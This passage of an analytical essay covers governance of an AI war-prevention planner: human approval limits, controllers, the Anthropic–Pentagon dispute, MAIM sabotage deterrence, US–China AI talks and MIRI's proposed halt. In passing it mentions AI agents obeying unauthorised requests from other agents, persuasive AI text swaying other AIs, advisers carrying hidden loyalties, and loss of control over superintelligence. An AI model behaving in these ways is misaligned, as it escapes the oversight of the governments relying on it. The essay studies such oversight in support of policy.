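Human approval is hardest to provide when time is short. If an AI delegate had 500 messages to send B overnight and an official spent two minutes on each, checking them would take almost 17 hours, but the cabinet has only 12. Officials could check only the messages that contain an offer or a threat, but the AI might fail to flag some that B's generals would read as threats. A slower exchange with fewer messages would probably be safer.

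Insisting on reversible steps can prevent a peace deal, because B may agree only if A does something it cannot undo, such as destroying missiles. A therefore cannot rule out every irreversible step, but it can demand much stronger evidence before taking one. It could also divide the step into parts, destroying a few missiles at a time while B does the same.

Using several AI systems works only while they remain independent. Systems from different developers, trained on different data, are less likely to all have the same fault, but they may still influence one another if they can communicate. OpenAI now tests whether its agents carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. A could keep its systems apart and let only people pass documents between them, but this would slow the work, and persuasive text from one AI might still influence another.

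The safeguards also work only if the cabinet uses them, and ministers with three hours left will be tempted to skip the second AI and the official who checks the claims. A could write the rules into law before the next crisis. The strictest rule should apply to plans that give the AI new authority. No such plan should take effect until a body that has not consulted the AI approves it. The authority should expire after a fixed period unless parliament votes to renew it.

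## Who would control the planner, and how would rival states respond?

A's parliament can write rules for an AI planner, but a company or a foreign ally may own the system. Whoever controls it can also use it to plan for war, since a tool that helps A's cabinet avoid fighting could just as easily search for the moves most likely to defeat B.

### When a company and a government disagree

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded access to Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance of Americans. According to Abiri (2026), citing American news reports in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the government then banned Claude across its agencies, and the department named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label no American company had publicly received before. Anthropic sued, calling the decision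 unlawful.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 February that American forces had used Claude in strikes in the Middle East hours after the ban. According to the accounts Abiri collects, Claude was the main AI tool of the American command running the campaign against Iran. It ran inside Palantir's Maven system and helped with intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations. Several of these accounts rely on unnamed sources, and they do not show how much Claude's output affected any particular strike. However, battle simulations are similar to the scenario planning that A's cabinet would use.

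Neither side could quickly get what it wanted. Anthropic's two limits allowed the model to suggest targets for people to approve. The government wanted to drop the model but had built it too deeply into classified systems to remove it at once. A's cabinet would also struggle to drop its planner if it lost faith in it during a crisis, unless it had already tested a replacement.

In January Anthropic had published a 79-page "constitution" for Claude. Under it, Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But the company told *Time* magazine that it would not necessarily train military models on the same text. Abiri concludes that whether AI identifies bombing targets should depend on legislatures, treaties and voters, not on one chief executive's courage. That seems right, although laws take years to pass, and Anthropic's refusal at least made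 the disagreement public. If another supplier had quietly accepted the department's terms, the public might never have heard about them.

### Four possible controllers

Besides a company, the controller could be one government, a coalition of democracies like the one Amodei proposes, or an international body.

| Controller | Who sets the goals | Who can stop the system | Who sees the plans | Do those affected have a say? |
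|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Executives and paying customers, within the law | The company, or a government with legal powers over it | The customer, and perhaps company staff | Only through the laws that bind the company |
| One government | The cabinet | The cabinet, or courts and parliament if they know enough | Officials with security clearance | A's voters, usually afterwards, and nobody in B |
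| Coalition of democracies | Member governments, by negotiation | Whichever members have a veto or host the computers | Selected officials in each member state | Voters in member states only |
| International body | Member states, under a charter | Its governing council, with the host country's cooperation | Its staff, and possibly rival governments | Every member government, but not necessarily its people |

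Control by one government gives the cabinet the fastest answers and the weakest outside check, so it also makes an AI-enabled coup easiest.

A coalition member may be unable to enforce its right to stop the AI if it does not control the computers. Suppose ten democracies share a planner that runs in American data centres. The other nine can vote to switch it off, but American technicians have to do it. One remedy is to encrypt the model and divide the key among the members, so that the AI runs only while at least six of them supply their parts. Any five could then stop it by refusing. However, the host could still run the planner alone if it had kept an unencrypted copy, and five nervous governments could shut the planner down at the worst point in a crisis.

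Of the four, only an international body would give B's government a formal say, though B's people still wouldn't have one if B is a dictatorship. Delegates from B might also learn how much A was prepared to concede, so the body would be better suited to establishing facts that both sides need than to writing A's strategy.

Creating such a body would be hard. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs once international controls were in place. The Soviet Union, which had no bombs yet, wanted the American ones destroyed first, and the plan failed. Today China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes President Donald Trump as opposing "any form of globalist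 regulation".

Any of these controllers could consult the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to contribute principles for an AI. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public's principles was less biased on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's, and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks. Abiri takes this as proof that public participation is feasible. It probably is for a chatbot, but the participants for A's planner would have to include villagers on B's side of the border and weigh lives against territory, which is much harder than agreeing that an AI should be impartial.

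### Should democracies build it at all?

Lazar and Pascal first ask whether democracies should allow anyone to pursue AGI, and they think that, as things stand, the answer is no. AGI could transform everyone's economy and politics, but a few people at a few companies are choosing to build it, which Lazar and Pascal call "self-evidently undemocratic". They reject the idea that AGI is inevitable and cite human cloning as a technology that societies decided to hold back.

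Lazar and Pascal think that even if voters chose AGI, consulting the public would not be enough, because a company that invites comments still decides what to ask and which answers to use. They argue that investors who have put in tens of billions of dollars will set the agenda whatever the company's legal structure. Their example is OpenAI, whose non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. He returned within five days, after employees and investors objected. Lazar and Pascal want close democratic oversight and a publicly funded alternative to the companies' AI. They also reject having some AGIs control others, because democratic institutions run by people would still not be in charge.

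"Self-evidently" is too strong. Elected legislatures could have restricted this work and mostly have not, which one could count as consent, though weak consent if they never debated the question. The comparison with cloning is also flawed, because no army needed human clones and a country that banned cloning lost nothing to its rivals. If one country voted against AGI, its rivals could still build it.

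### How peace planning looks from the other side

If a state announces that its new AI is for preventing war, a rival learns almost nothing, because a government that wanted to dominate that rival would make the same announcement. The rival has good reasons to worry even if the state is sincere.

The planner's information about B's launchers and leader would also help A attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that AI might locate hidden mobile launchers and missile submarines, which allow a country to hit back after a first strike. They fear this could give one state a "strategic monopoly" and leave its rivals subject to its will. Even if the planner never recommended force, A could use it to get a better deal in every negotiation. If A's goals include democracy and human rights, a dictator in B would have reason to fear the plan even if it worked as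 A promised.

Something similar happened in March 1983, when President Reagan proposed a missile defence that he hoped would make nuclear weapons obsolete. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, called it an attempt to disarm his country, since a state with a working shield could strike first without fearing retaliation. Reagan later offered to share the technology. At their 1986 meeting in Reykjavik, Mikhail Gorbachev replied that the Americans would not even share milking machines. China could raise a similar objection to an offer to share a peace planner while the United States restricts its access to chips.

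A could reassure B better by doing things that B can check. For example, A could let B's inspectors confirm how much computing power the planner uses, or give B the same forecasts about border incidents that A's cabinet receives.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

If reassurance fails, B may threaten sabotage. When rivals threaten each other this way, Hendrycks and colleagues call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

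Suppose state A is considering a rush to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If A succeeded, it could dominate its rival, state B. If A lost control of the AI, B would be in danger too. B would therefore have a reason to disable the project either way, perhaps by secretly damaging a training run or, in the extreme case, bombing a data centre. A can foresee this, so it does not rush. The threat of sabotage is also a response to the commitment problem that a rising power creates, which is that it cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength against its rivals.

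Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. A modest adviser built on an existing language model would probably not provoke sabotage. A planner that could outmanoeuvre B in every crisis might, so A would have to prove more to B about its planner as the planner improved.

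The most serious objection is that B may not be able to tell whether A has crossed the line. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but a training run that leads to superintelligence may look like any other. If B reviews its intelligence every month and has a 1 per cent chance each time of wrongly concluding that A has crossed the line, the chance of at least one false alarm over five years is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or 45 per cent. If A watches B in the same way, the chance that at least one of them raises a false alarm is 70 per cent. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, and this was soon confirmed when no missiles arrived, but an analyst who suspects a secret AI breakthrough gets no such confirmation.

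Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in 2025 that AI deterrence is still the best option available. One argument for it is that nuclear deterrence also worked without perfectly clear limits. Another is that large AI projects need huge data centres and many employees, which spies can watch. Such spying helps while progress depends on size, but it would help much less if a company made its breakthrough with better methods in a data centre that B had already inspected.

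Another objection is that sabotage may only delay a project. Suppose A is 12 months from finishing, each attack sets it back three months, and B needs four months to prepare each one. A still gains one month in every four and finishes after three years. The Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran kept enriching uranium. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger and more secret weapons programme. A defender of MAIM can answer that two extra years are valuable if the governments use them to negotiate, and that the threat of sabotage may stop some races from starting.

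Sabotage could also start the war that the planner was meant to prevent. A could mistake an attack on its data centres for the opening of a wider offensive. That danger is supposed to deter A from racing, but a government that thinks the project is almost finished may hurry or hide it instead. Building data centres far from cities would save lives in an attack, but it would also make the attack easier for B's leaders to justify.

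MAIM therefore seems more convincing as a description of B's incentives than as a way to keep the peace.

### The same adviser on both sides

B might feel less threatened if both governments used the same AI, which they could do by sharing one system or running separate copies. This would help them agree on how badly a war would go and remove the fear that the other side's adviser was secretly better. But any faults in the AI would affect both governments.

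Suppose an adviser has a 10 per cent chance in any crisis of mistaking the other side's defensive moves for preparations to attack.

| False warning reaches | Advisers with unrelated errors | Advisers that always err together |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments | 1% | 10% |
| At least one government | 19% | 10% |

If war starts only when both governments panic, advisers that err together are ten times as dangerous as advisers that err independently. If one panicking government is enough, advisers that err together are safer, because there are fewer crises in which anyone receives a false warning. A and B's crisis could be of either kind, depending on what A does when it panics. B might stay calm after a rude message, but not after an air strike.

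Copies of one model would not always make the same mistakes, since they would read different secret files. In the CSIS tests, the same model also gave more aggressive advice to one country than to another. But models from different companies are less independent than they seem. Elliot Kim and colleagues reported in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that when two models both got a question wrong in one test set, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

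If both governments used identical copies of the planner, each could ask its own copy what the other's was likely to recommend. This might prevent some misunderstandings, but B could also try thousands of threats on its copy and choose the one most likely to make A's copy recommend a concession.

A mixed arrangement seems better. Each government would keep its own adviser, preferably from a different developer than the other's, and the two governments would jointly choose a forecaster for a short list of factual questions, such as how long a launcher takes to prepare. Both governments would need to audit the forecaster for hidden loyalties before trusting it, and their advisers could then challenge its answers.

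### Where the US–China dialogue stands

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one replaces "AI" with Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

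Paul Triolo, a technology analyst interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country could trigger a warning. Each government would first have to require its companies to report such incidents, and then the two would have to agree which were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the September deal may be close to the most that current relations allow.

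Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement. The Chinese account of the meeting mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report on volny.centrum.cz. The report also asks whether a person would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. In 2024 Xi and Joe Biden agreed on a narrower rule, that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

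Even if both governments kept to the new understanding, it would restrict planners very little. It would have allowed the reported use of Claude in the Iran campaign as long as people approved the strikes. A's generals could likewise let an AI write the whole war plan and have one minister sign it.

The next round of talks was due on 27 November, according to a Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither government appears to have published results by the start of December. The two governments have promised to warn each other but have not yet published a procedure for doing so. The American government tightened its chip restrictions on 16 November, and on 1 December China's commerce ministry accused it of trying to suppress Chinese AI, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami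 in December, and their trade truce ends on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### An agreement to halt

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, think it would be pointless to choose who controls a superintelligent planner. They believe nobody knows how to give such an AI the goals its developers intend, so nobody would control it, and it would probably kill everyone whichever country built it. They want governments to agree to halt development until someone can show that it is safe to continue.

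In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that enforced several rules:

- A ban on training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations, roughly a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have needed, and monitoring of runs above 10²².
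- Registration and monitoring of any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden group could not break the ban quickly.
- Limits on research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating harder to detect.
- Inspections, protection for whistleblowers and pressure on countries that refuse to join, with sabotage of a dangerous project as a last resort.

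The last resort resembles MAIM, but members would have agreed beforehand on what counts as a breach and how to look for one, which would reduce the risk of false alarms. Chips are also easier to track than ideas, because very few factories can make the most advanced chips.

Ideas would be harder to limit than computation. If better methods made training three times as efficient each year, then after three years a permitted training run could do what would take 27 times as much computation today. The limit would have to keep falling, or inspectors would have to police research, which no arms treaty has done on this scale. The inspectors would need access to military data centres and the power to question scientists, which would raise the same questions about who controlled them as about who controlled the planner. Somebody would also have to decide when it was safe to resume development, and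 a country that was behind when the halt began might suspect the leading country of wanting to keep it behind.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that voluntary industry pauses cannot end the race for military advantage, though a binding agreement with inspections is a stronger measure. Hendrycks's co-author Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. According to VOA, he wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of an AI 1,000 times smarter than they are, and called for researchers to leave the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, while Trump has vowed not to let anyone "stifle" it.

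A halt's appeal depends mainly on how likely one thinks the disaster MIRI warns of is, and experts disagree enormously about that. A's cabinet would lose less than it first appears, because the draft would leave existing, safer AI in use, and that may be enough for a basic scenario planner. A could keep its forecasts and lists of options, and B would have less reason to fear that A was about to build something B could not resist.
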